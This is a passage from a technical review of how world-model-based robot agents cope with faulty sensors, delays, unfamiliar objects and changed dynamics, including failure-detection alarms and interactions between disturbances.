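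**Removing sensors during training.** In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) randomly removed sensors while training DreamerV3 on tasks including simulated driving, to prepare it for missing data. They report that the model could still form consistent latent states from the remaining sensors. However, a failing camera often produces glare or noise rather than no signal, and this training does not teach an agent which sensor to ignore.

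*Dynamical modeling of nonlinear latent factors in multiscale neural activity* (2025) removed time steps from brain recordings during training, and the model bridged the gaps with its learned dynamics. It then decoded behaviour more reliably from incomplete recordings, and the benefit grew with the number of missing samples. This is better evidence of robustness, although the model was not used for control.

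**Other kinds and lengths of mask.** None of these studies trains a controller on one kind of mask and tests it on a very different one, but the video encoders provide partial evidence. VideoMAEv2 was pretrained with masks throughout, yet its agent never succeeded when the evaluators masked the video. In pretraining, the encoder skips masked patches, whereas in the test it processed zeros as if they were part of the scene. V-JEPA 2.1 performed far better under the same change, so what a model learns to predict probably matters too, though the two models also learned from different videos.

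The experiments with random delays come closest to a direct test, because an image that has not arrived leaves a gap. Under longer delays, filling the gaps with the prior worked better than filling them with zeros. No delay exceeded the training maximum, so it is still unknown how well either method works when a gap is longer than any the agent has trained on.

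## Can an agent tell when its model or its sensors have become unreliable?

Bad images are rarely flagged, so an agent has to detect them from the mismatch between the images it predicted and the ones it received. But the same mismatch appears when the camera is working and the physics has changed.

### Measuring the mismatch

In an RSSM, the natural measure is surprise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior $q$ from the prior $p$. For Gaussians with means $\mu_q$ and $\mu_p$ and standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_p$, it is

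$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac12$$

Suppose the prior for the block's position has a mean of 0 and the posterior has a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The surprise is 3²/2, or 4.5. If the prior had a standard deviation of 3 instead, the same posterior would give a surprise of about 1.2.

Surprise can be low even when an image is bad. An image that adds no information leaves the posterior equal to the prior, so its surprise is zero.

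### Choosing sensors by surprise

WISER, the method of Zollicoffer and colleagues, uses surprise to decide which sensors to ignore. It relies on the training with randomly removed sensors described earlier. At each control step, the agent does the following:

1. It encodes each sensor's data alone, with the others set to zero, and calculates the surprise.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
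3. Starting with all the sensors, it removes them one by one in that order and recalculates the surprise each time.
4. It acts on the latent state that had the lowest surprise in steps 1 and 3.

With seven sensors, this takes at most 14 calculations, while checking every combination would take 127.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested WISER on three tasks in the driving simulator CARLA: stopping at a sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. The inputs included a camera, a laser scanner and several bird's-eye maps. Up to five of them failed at once, through random noise, glare that whitened the whole frame, unstable brightness or stale frames repeated for several steps. WISER's scores fell least as more inputs failed, while an ordinary DreamerV3 agent's scores often dropped to around zero or below. WISER also did better than RME, a method that removes sensors during training but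 cannot choose which ones to ignore afterwards. Under random noise, WISER roughly matched an agent trained on that noise.

In Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, the agent had three overlapping camera views. The failures here included occlusion, and WISER again outperformed the three alternatives.

At least one sensor always worked in these tests. Fog or darkness could affect every camera at once, and WISER would still pick the least surprising combination, however bad it was.

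The supplement by Zollicoffer and colleagues also shows some sharp drops in performance under strong random noise and unstable brightness, especially on the four-lane road at the fourth level of intensity. An exhaustive search over all combinations had similar drops, so WISER's shortcut is not the main cause. More likely, the least surprising sensors are not always the most useful. With stale frames, performance declined almost steadily on all three tasks. Stale frames are probably hard to reject because they are normal images and, in slow traffic, may differ little from the prediction.

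**A single camera.** With only one sensor, the agent has to choose between the image and its own prediction. WISER's main test for this does not use surprise. The model rebuilds the image without using any history, and the agent calculates the average error over the $N$ pixel values:

$$M(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i-\hat x_i|$$

The agent accepts the image if this error is below a threshold set five standard deviations from the normal average. Otherwise it cleans the image by rebuilding it using the history, then tests the result. If the rebuilt image also fails, the agent discards it and continues from the prior. When it later accepts a clean image, it resets its memory to correct any drift.

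On the four-lane road, this method scored higher than an ordinary agent, a standard noise filter and HRSSM, a model designed to ignore irrelevant detail. Corrupting more of the frames generally did more harm than corrupting them more strongly, probably because it left the agent with fewer good images to correct its predictions.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried rejecting images on this task using either surprise or a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random noise. The table gives average scores with 75 percent and 87.5 percent of observations corrupted.

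| Corruption | Classifier, 75% | Surprise, 75% | Classifier, 87.5% | Surprise, 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 | 391 | 164 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 | −439 | −18 |
| Unstable brightness | −466 | 72 | −1,237 | 39 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 | −717 | 55 |
| Occlusion | 484 | 276 | 229 | 258 |

The classifier rejects the noise it learned better than surprise does, but it fails badly on three kinds of corruption it never encountered. Surprise avoids these failures. The scores have wide error margins (242 ± 288 for surprise under random noise, for example), so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

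Rejecting bad inputs can also help an agent carry out an emergency response. In a demonstration with an unfamiliar event, such as an accident or a blocked road, the ordinary agent failed every time. Ordering it to respond, for instance by pulling over, reduced the failure rate to 63 percent, and adding WISER reduced it to 7.7 percent. One failure in 13 attempts would give 7.7 percent, so that figure may come from very few trials.

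### A broken sensor or a changed world?

How an agent should respond to a surprise of 4.5 depends on its cause. The agent should trust its prediction if the camera glitched, but trust the image and correct its model if the table has become slippery.

WISER keeps the sensor readings that best match the model's prediction, which can be a mistake when the dynamics change. Suppose the model predicts the block is at 0, but it has slid to 3. Two working cameras show it at 3, and a third has frozen and still shows it at 0. The frozen camera gives the lowest surprise, so the agent keeps it and ignores the two that work. The CARLA and Safety Gymnasium comparisons corrupted only the sensors, so they did not test this case. A small test in the game Crafter did change the rules, by making harmless-looking cows attack the player. WISER's selection raised the average score there, but Zollicoffer and colleagues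 treat the result as exploratory.

Statisticians have studied this ambiguity for decades. Unlike an error in one observation, a disturbance to the state affects later states. Ruckdeschel, Spangl and Pupashenko (2012), in *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers*, explain that a filter should ignore the observation error and follow the disturbance as fast as possible, but cannot immediately tell them apart. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, conclude that the belief state should then have two peaks, one near the prediction and one far from it. An estimate between the peaks could put the block where neither explanation allows it to be.

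Later observations can show whether a strange image came from a sensor glitch or a real change. Suppose that glitches affect 1 percent of images, independently of one another, and that a block is just as likely to really jump to a new place. After one image showing the block in a new place, the two explanations are equally probable. If the next image shows it in the same new place, a glitch must have occurred twice for the jump not to be real, so the probability of a real jump rises to about 99 percent.

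This reasoning fails if the fault persists, as when someone knocks the camera sideways. But a lasting fault may still produce a different pattern of errors than changed physics would. For example, the sliding block from earlier might be released at 1 metre per second on a surface where the model expects a coefficient of friction of 0.5. The table shows how many centimetres ahead of its predicted position the block appears if the agent does not correct its prediction.

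| Cause | At release | After 0.1 seconds | After 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera knocked sideways | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Friction halved | 0 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Camera frozen | 0 | −7.5 | −10.2 |

The knocked camera gives a constant error, while the error from lower friction grows as the block slides. The frozen camera is still hard to identify, because a block stuck to the table would look the same. Some changes also take time to show, so the filter of Fisch and colleagues keeps several explanations and can revise them when later observations show that a trend had already changed.

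**Agreement between sensors.** A second sensor can help an agent tell a stuck block from a frozen camera. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends testing each sensor separately by dividing the squared gap between its measurement and the prediction by the gap's expected variance. If the gap is 4, and the prediction and the sensor each have a variance of 1, the result is 16/2, or 8. A value this high would occur by chance only about once in 200 measurements. A moving average of these values can reveal a sensor that is slowly getting worse.

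In the textbook's example, rain degrades a camera while the radar works normally, so the filter gives the camera less weight. If the camera and radar agreed with each other but not with the model's prediction, the error would more likely be in the model. Their agreement is strong evidence only if the two sensors are unlikely to fail together.

An agent could also use WISER's two measures, surprise and reconstruction error, together to narrow down what has gone wrong. Reconstruction error depends only on a single image, so glare can raise it but changed friction should not. High surprise with normal reconstruction error would therefore suggest changed dynamics, a late command or a stale frame. Zollicoffer and colleagues use the two measures as alternatives, not in combination.

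An agent can also act to find out what has gone wrong. In Push-T, it could move without touching the block. If the image shows the movement, the camera is not frozen. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) develops this idea for a space robot, which rotates in ways chosen to distinguish sensor damage from a moving scene or poor viewing conditions.

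**Looking for one kind of fault.** Total prediction error can even fall when something breaks. Suppose an arm normally moves 1 mm further than the model predicts. If a weak motor shortens the movement by 1 mm, the prediction becomes perfect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, therefore look only for errors that a particular fault could cause. Their method, ACTUS, tests whether something rotates or rescales the agent's commands before the robot carries them out. It uses the score

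$$s_t = J_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the prediction error after subtracting the model's usual bias. $J_t$ describes how the prediction would change under each suspected fault, and $\Sigma_t$ describes the usual spread of the errors. Suppose that rotating the commands by one degree would move the prediction by (1, 0), and that errors in both directions normally have a variance of 1. An error of (3, 5) then gives a score of 3, which suggests a rotation of three degrees. The 5 does not count, because no rotation would cause it.

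ACTUS adds up these scores over several steps, raises an alarm if the total is too large, and then corrects the commands. On Push-T with faulty commands, this raised the success rate from 65.0 to 86.2 percent. On a real arm, it found an offset in the base joint that the joint's sensor did not register, and reduced the error in reaching a target from about 36 mm to between 3 and 5.5 mm.

An agent can detect smaller faults with more data, but Li and colleagues prove that there is a limit. If all the episodes come from one recording session, no number of them can reveal a fault smaller than the model's normal variation between sessions, unless the agent also has a fault-free recording from that same session. A rotated camera might also produce errors much like those from rotated commands, so an alarm does not prove that the motors are at fault.

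### Removing objects that the model cannot predict

Sometimes the camera and the physics are both fine, but the scene contains something the model never learned to represent. Discarding the image would then mean discarding a real obstacle. ReOI, the method of Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, hides the object from the model and puts it back into the prediction afterwards:

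1. The world model predicts the outcome of a familiar, safe action sequence.
2. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, compares the first and fifth predicted frames. It flags objects that have vanished or become distorted.
3. Image-editing models cut these objects out and fill the gaps with background.
4. The world model predicts the outcome of each candidate plan from the edited image.
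5. The program pastes the objects back into every predicted frame, using estimated depth to decide what should be in front.

The same language model then rejects dangerous plans and selects one of the rest. The new prediction may show the arm passing through a pasted object, because the world model did not account for the object. This is a useful warning, since the robot should not touch the object anyway.

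Chen and colleagues tested ReOI with a robot arm that had to move a toy pepper into a pan. They added a box, a kettle and a pressure cooker that were absent from DINO-WM's training data. TrustRegion, the third method in the table, rejects any prediction that is too far from the training data.

| Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 20% | 40% |
| TrustRegion | 0% | 10% |
| ReOI with DINO-WM | 70% | 10% |

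TrustRegion has an alarm but no useful fallback, so it prevented most collisions but also every success. ReOI's advantage over DINO-WM is large but uncertain, because each method had only 10 trials. The 95 percent intervals are 40 to 89 percent for ReOI and 6 to 51 percent for DINO-WM.

Part of ReOI's improvement in image quality comes from pasting the unfamiliar objects back. To measure the rest, Chen and colleagues removed these objects from both the predicted and the real images. With ReOI, the similarity between them still rose from 0.63 to 0.79, where 1 means identical, so the objects had also spoiled the predictions for the robot and the pepper. However, the decoder that turns latent states into images had received extra training on scenes with such objects, so they were not new to every part of the system. The method covers only objects that stay still.

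### Uncertainty estimates as alarms

An agent can calculate surprise only after an observation arrives, but a model can estimate its uncertainty beforehand. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model on normal runs to predict a standard deviation for each number in the next latent state, and used the average as an alarm score. In Push-T, the score rose both when they changed the block's colour and when they reduced or removed friction, so a high score does not show which kind of change occurred.

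*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares three scores from one world model on four surgical tasks. The model turns random noise into a plausible outcome of the robot's last few commands. The paper's own method runs the model backwards from the real image to recover the noise that would have produced it. If this noise is too far from the centre of the normal distribution, the outcome was unlikely under the model, and the method raises an alarm.

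The table gives false alarms as a share of successful runs and missed failures as a share of failed ones. The surgical tests used 80 successful and 320 failed runs. The tests by Ward and colleagues used seven normal and nine failed runs of a real two-armed robot handling cables.

| Test and alarm score | False alarms (%) | Missed failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgical tasks, wrist camera** | | |
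| Noise recovered from the real outcome | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| The same, without the robot's commands | 3.8 | 16.6 |
| Prediction error | 7.5 | 80.3 |
| Spread of 16 sampled predictions | 0 | 95.9 |
| **Surgical tasks, both cameras** | | |
| Disagreement among three policies | 2.5 | 67.8 |
| **Two-armed robot** | | |
| Predicted standard deviation | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Prediction error | 11.7 | 12.5 |

Uncertainty detects failures well on the two-armed robot but almost never detects them on the surgical tasks. The threshold is not the main reason, because the spread of predictions still missed 93 percent of failures after Huang and colleagues adjusted the threshold afterwards to allow 5 percent false alarms. But they had adapted the uncertainty score to a different kind of model, so this does not directly repeat the earlier test. The results for the two-armed robot also come from very few runs.

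The surgical tests include both sensor faults and changed responses to commands. The best score detected a frozen wrist camera in 9 of 10 runs, blood on the lens in all 40, and distorted motion commands in all 20. Without the robot's commands as input, it detected only 2 of 10 frozen cameras and 11 of 20 command faults. The commands help because a still image suggests a fault mainly when the robot should have moved. The score detects all three faults well, but an agent would need other evidence to tell them apart.

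Requiring the wrist camera and the fixed camera to agree removed the two false alarms in 80 successful runs, but the detection rate fell from 95.6 to 45.6 percent. The fixed camera missed many faults visible only up close.

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can fail to warn of unreliable predictions, even when the inputs are unfamiliar. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five predictors of the next latent state alongside Dreamer's RSSM on four simulated control tasks. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. They attribute this to rollouts drifting back towards familiar latent states, where the predictors agree even though the robot's actual state is different. The model also overestimated rewards during these rollouts,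 so a planner could prefer a plan because its prediction had drifted.

Other tests show that disagreement is useful only under some conditions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that even separately trained models underestimated their errors by a factor of 5.2 after 100 steps. Ranges that should have contained 68 percent of outcomes contained only 15 percent.

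Ensemble variance can also combine uncertainty from randomness with uncertainty from a lack of data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) therefore separates the two. Without this separation, an agent might treat a harmless random event, such as a coin toss, as unfamiliar and dangerous, and avoid it.

An unusual situation does not always lead to failure, and Ward and colleagues warn that a harmless change in the background could trigger their alarm. *RAFAIL* (2026) tries to avoid this by monitoring only the relationships between objects that matter for the task. On three real robot tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the best alternative and 50 percent for guessing. Conformal calibration does not solve the problem, because its guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, as *Foresight*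 (2026) notes.

An alarm also has to come early enough for the agent to respond. When Huang and colleagues replayed the failures that their wrist-camera score had detected, the average delay was 0.98 seconds, with 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens and 1.7 seconds for a frozen camera. *CheckVLA* (2026) examined 140 failures that remained after a world model had monitored and corrected a mobile robot. Missed or late alarms were the main cause of 31.4 percent of them, and ambiguous predictions during occlusion or contact were the main cause of 18.6 percent. Another 5.0 percent were runs that would have succeeded without an unnecessary intervention.

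## What happens when these disturbances occur together?

A warehouse robot may have to push an unfamiliar load while its camera lags and its own arm blocks part of the view. Most of the experiments described so far changed only one of these conditions. Adding up their results to estimate the combined effect can be misleading, because an agent copes with one disturbance by relying on something that another disturbance may remove.

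### How survivable disturbances can become fatal

Suppose a single number $x$ measures how far a pole leans from upright, and the agent's model has learned that

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the action. Without any action, the lean grows by 20 percent per step. The controller cancels this growth by choosing $u_t = -1.2\,\hat x_t$, where $\hat x_t$ is its estimate of the lean. If the model and the estimate are both right, the pole is upright after one step.

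If the true factor is 1.8 instead of 1.2, the lean at the next step with current observations is $1.8x_t - 1.2x_t = 0.6x_t$. The action is too weak, but the lean still shrinks to 60 percent of its previous value at each step because each new observation lets the controller correct the remaining lean.

In the next case, the factor is 1.2 again and every observation arrives one step late. The controller predicts the current state from the last one it observed, $\hat x_t = 1.2\,x_{t-1} + u_{t-1}$. The prediction is correct because the model is correct. The controller responds to a disturbance one step late, but the delay causes no lasting harm.

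With both changes, the prediction is too low by $0.6\,x_{t-1}$, and the lean follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.6\,x_t + 0.72\,x_{t-1}$$

A lean that changes by a constant factor $\lambda$ per step must satisfy $\lambda^2 = 0.6\lambda + 0.72$, so $\lambda$ is 1.2 or −0.6. The larger root soon dominates, so the lean grows by a factor approaching 1.2 per step until the pole falls. The wrong model now harms both the estimate and the choice of action based on it.

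Masking every second observation has a similar effect. After each observation, the controller takes an action that should bring the lean to zero. At the next step it receives no observation, so it treats the lean as zero and does nothing. But 60 percent of the lean remains and grows by a factor of 1.8, so the lean increases by a factor of 1.08 every two steps.

| Observations | True factor 1.2 | True factor 1.8 | Largest true factor before the lean grows |
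|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Reaches zero | Shrinks to 0.6 per step | 2.20 |
| Every second one masked | Reaches zero | Grows by 1.08 every two steps | 1.77 |
| One step late | Reaches zero | Grows by about 1.2 per step | 1.65 |
| Late, and every second one masked | Reaches zero | Grows by 1.8 every two steps | 1.56 |

The delay cuts the margin for model error by more than half, from 1.00 to 0.45 above the learned factor. An evaluator who tested the delay with the ordinary factor would find no lasting loss and would miss the smaller margin.

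This example is an illustration, not evidence about neural world models. Real dynamics are more complex, and this controller never learns. An agent that updated its model could recover, because it could calculate the true factor from two successive observations and the action between them.

### Measuring an interaction

Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the shares of normal performance that an agent loses under each disturbance alone, and $L_{AB}$ the share it loses under both. The interaction is

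$$I = L_{AB} - (L_A + L_B)$$

If the interaction is positive, the combined loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses. The interaction is very large in the earlier example with the trap. Randomness of 0.1 alone reduces the value by 10 percent and a one-step delay alone does not reduce it, but together they reduce it by 91 percent. That agent has a perfect model and the best possible policy, so an interaction can occur without model error.

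A negative interaction is harder to interpret because an agent normally can't lose more than 100 percent of its performance. If each of two disturbances alone reduces performance by 60 percent, the losses sum to 120 percent, so the combined loss will normally be smaller than the sum.

Measuring an interaction also takes many episodes, because the estimate combines four success rates. With 50 episodes per condition and success rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval is about ±28 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±10 points takes about 380 episodes per condition.

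### Agents without a world model

In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) come closest to a crossed test. They trained an agent to walk with a simulated two-legged robot under normal conditions. They then hid some of its sensor readings, such as joint angles, and also changed the dynamics by making the torso heavier or delaying actions. In one severe setting, hiding the readings alone reduced performance by 19 percent, and changing the dynamics alone reduced it by 27 percent. Together they reduced it by 77 percent, 31 points more than the sum of the separate losses.

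Their explanation is that the agent needs to know the dynamics to estimate its state, and needs to know its state to learn the dynamics. For example, if a robot with a loose wheel drifts off course, it can't tell whether it started from the wrong place or whether its wheels are faulty.

However, the severe setting is not typical. Across 120 configurations, the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5 percent of normal performance in about 13 percent of cases, and by a smaller amount in another 12 percent. In the remaining three quarters, the combination was no worse than the sum. Interactions above the 5 percent threshold were more common with an action delay (about 23 percent of configurations) than without one (about 9 percent), and the largest reached 52 percent of normal performance. These results show that severe interactions can happen, but they do not establish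 the paper's suggestion that the two kinds of uncertainty generally multiply. The agent was also a recurrent policy with a memory but no world model, so it did not plan with explicit predictions that a wrong model could make inaccurate.

Banerjee and Goan also propose a warning signal, $\kappa$, which combines the prediction error of five small dynamics models with a measure of how much information the agent is missing. It averaged 0.04 under normal conditions, 0.09 with masked sensors, 0.33 with an action delay and 0.50 with both. This ordering is weak evidence that $\kappa$ detects confusion, because the measure of missing information uses the true delay and the true share of masked sensors, so a one-step delay adds 0.3 by definition. A deployed agent would often not know the delay or the share of masked sensors. When $\kappa$ is high, the agent is supposed to pause its task and make movements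 that reveal what has changed, but the experiments do not test this response.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, combined more disturbances. In Hopper, they varied the one-legged robot's friction, mass and motor strength, occasionally pushed its torso, added noise to its motors and delayed its actions by one or two steps. In Pusher, where an arm pushes an object to a goal, they varied the physics and the time between commands and added sensor noise. They tested two agents trained to be robust, neither of which plans with a world model. The combined disturbances did more harm than any one alone and left both agents with less than half their normal scores.

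This does not show a positive interaction. In Hopper, the delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, and the changed dynamics alone reduced it by even more, so the separate losses add up to more than 100 percent. Chen and colleagues also used only one combined setting per task, and none of the settings included masking.

### Partial tests with world models

No published study appears to test combinations of changed dynamics, delayed actions and missing observations, each at several levels of severity, on an agent that plans with a learned world model. Several experiments cover part of the question.

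*Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) tested DINO-WM with ten camera problems, including darkness, occlusion, frame loss and delay, but only one at a time. On 50 drawer tasks, the success rate was 60 percent with clean images and 66 percent with a delay of either 5 or 10 steps, differences that could be due to chance. Yet the delay strongly changed how the planner ranked the same 300 candidate plans. The plan that ranked first with clean images had a median rank of 32 with a 5-step delay and 89.5 with a 10-step delay. As in the example with the pole, an unchanged success rate does not show how much margin remains for a second disturbance.

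Their results also show why a crossed test should record which observations the planner uses. With a 10-step delay, LeWorldModel still succeeded on 12 of 15 cube tasks that it had solved with clean images. But a delayed image reached the planner in only five of the 15, and LeWorldModel succeeded on two of those five. An agent that rarely replans might never encounter the combination being tested.

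The hoisting experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined each of two delays with each of two rates of frame loss. For the controller that held the last image, the drops in performance from delay and from missing frames roughly added up, while the world model did about equally well in all four conditions. This fits the pole example, where a correct model copes with delay and masking together. But the hoisting model was given the relevant physical quantities, so the experiment did not test what happens when the physics differs from the model. Zollicoffer and colleagues used stale frames, which show the past while hiding the present, but they did not change the physics either.

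**Delay with hidden velocities.** Karamzade and colleagues (2024) gave the running robot HalfCheetah a fixed observation delay of 5 steps and removed a growing share of the velocities from its observations. With all velocities present, the Extended version of Dreamer and DC-AC both had returns of about 3,500. As more velocities were removed, Extended continued to perform well, but DC-AC became much worse. Unlike DC-AC, Extended uses earlier observations through its latent state, so it can infer speed from changes in position. D-TRPO, a 2021 method that predicts the present state with a transformer, was also robust to the missing velocities, but its return was only about 1,500 even with all of them present.

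The test shows that a world model's memory can make up for missing variables even when every observation is late. It can't show whether the missing variables and the delay interact, because it didn't include a condition with hidden velocities but no delay.

**Delay with action noise.** Karamzade and colleagues (2025) added random noise to HalfCheetah's actions and delayed observations by 0 to 10 steps. The table gives average returns.

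| Noise variance | DCAC | Encoding | Stack-Dreamer | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,841 | 4,189 | 1,960 | 4,985 |
| 0.2 | 2,061 | 3,539 | 1,609 | 3,400 |
| 0.4 | 1,736 | 2,598 | 1,253 | 2,348 |
| 0.6 | 1,177 | 1,769 | 720 | 1,708 |
| 0.8 | 624 | 855 | 336 | 1,093 |
| 1.0 | 147 | 384 | 65 | 588 |

Commands range from −1 to 1, so even a variance of 0.2 (a standard deviation of 0.45) is a lot of noise. DA-Dreamer does best without noise and at the two highest noise levels. At the levels in between, Encoding has a higher average return, but its lead is clear only at 0.4. At a variance of 1, DA-Dreamer retains 12 percent of its noise-free return, which is very little but more than any other method retains.

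The trap example gives a reason to expect noise and delay to interact, but the table isn't enough to confirm this. Noise this strong would make running difficult even without delay, and the test had no undelayed agent with the same noise to compare against.

Noise may also reduce the benefit of handling delays well. On the Meta-World task of pressing a button past a wall, with delays of about 10 steps and a noise variance of 0.25, DA-Dreamer succeeded in 49 percent of attempts, and the simpler agent that treats the newest image as current succeeded in 47 percent. Without noise, and with delays twice as long, they succeeded in 91 and 12 percent. The shorter delay probably helped the simpler agent, but DA-Dreamer did much worse despite it. DA-Dreamer's 49 percent has a margin of 26 points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

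In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent can reuse a world model designed for random delays on a new task. Their agent, CausalDreamer, divides each observation into groups, such as positions and velocities, and learns how strongly each group should influence the latent states of the others. The researchers call these learned influences an implicit causal graph. The model also uses a weighted average of recent actions, which is meant to identify the action now taking effect.

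With observation delays of 1 to 5 steps, CausalDreamer generally outperformed DreamerV3 and two other methods on eight simulated control tasks. Zhao and colleagues reused the world model from one task to start training on a related one, such as moving from standing to running with the same two-legged robot. The agent usually learned faster this way than from scratch.

This transfer does not test delay combined with changed dynamics, because only the reward changed and the robot and its physics stayed the same. Testing the combination would require changing the robot's mass or motor strength, with and without the delay, while keeping the task the same. Reusing any trained world model might also have helped, since the study doesn't transfer DreamerV3's model for comparison. The weighted average also can't identify each random delay, because the model calculates the weights from its previous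 latent state while the environment draws every delay independently. The weights can reflect at most which delays are typical.
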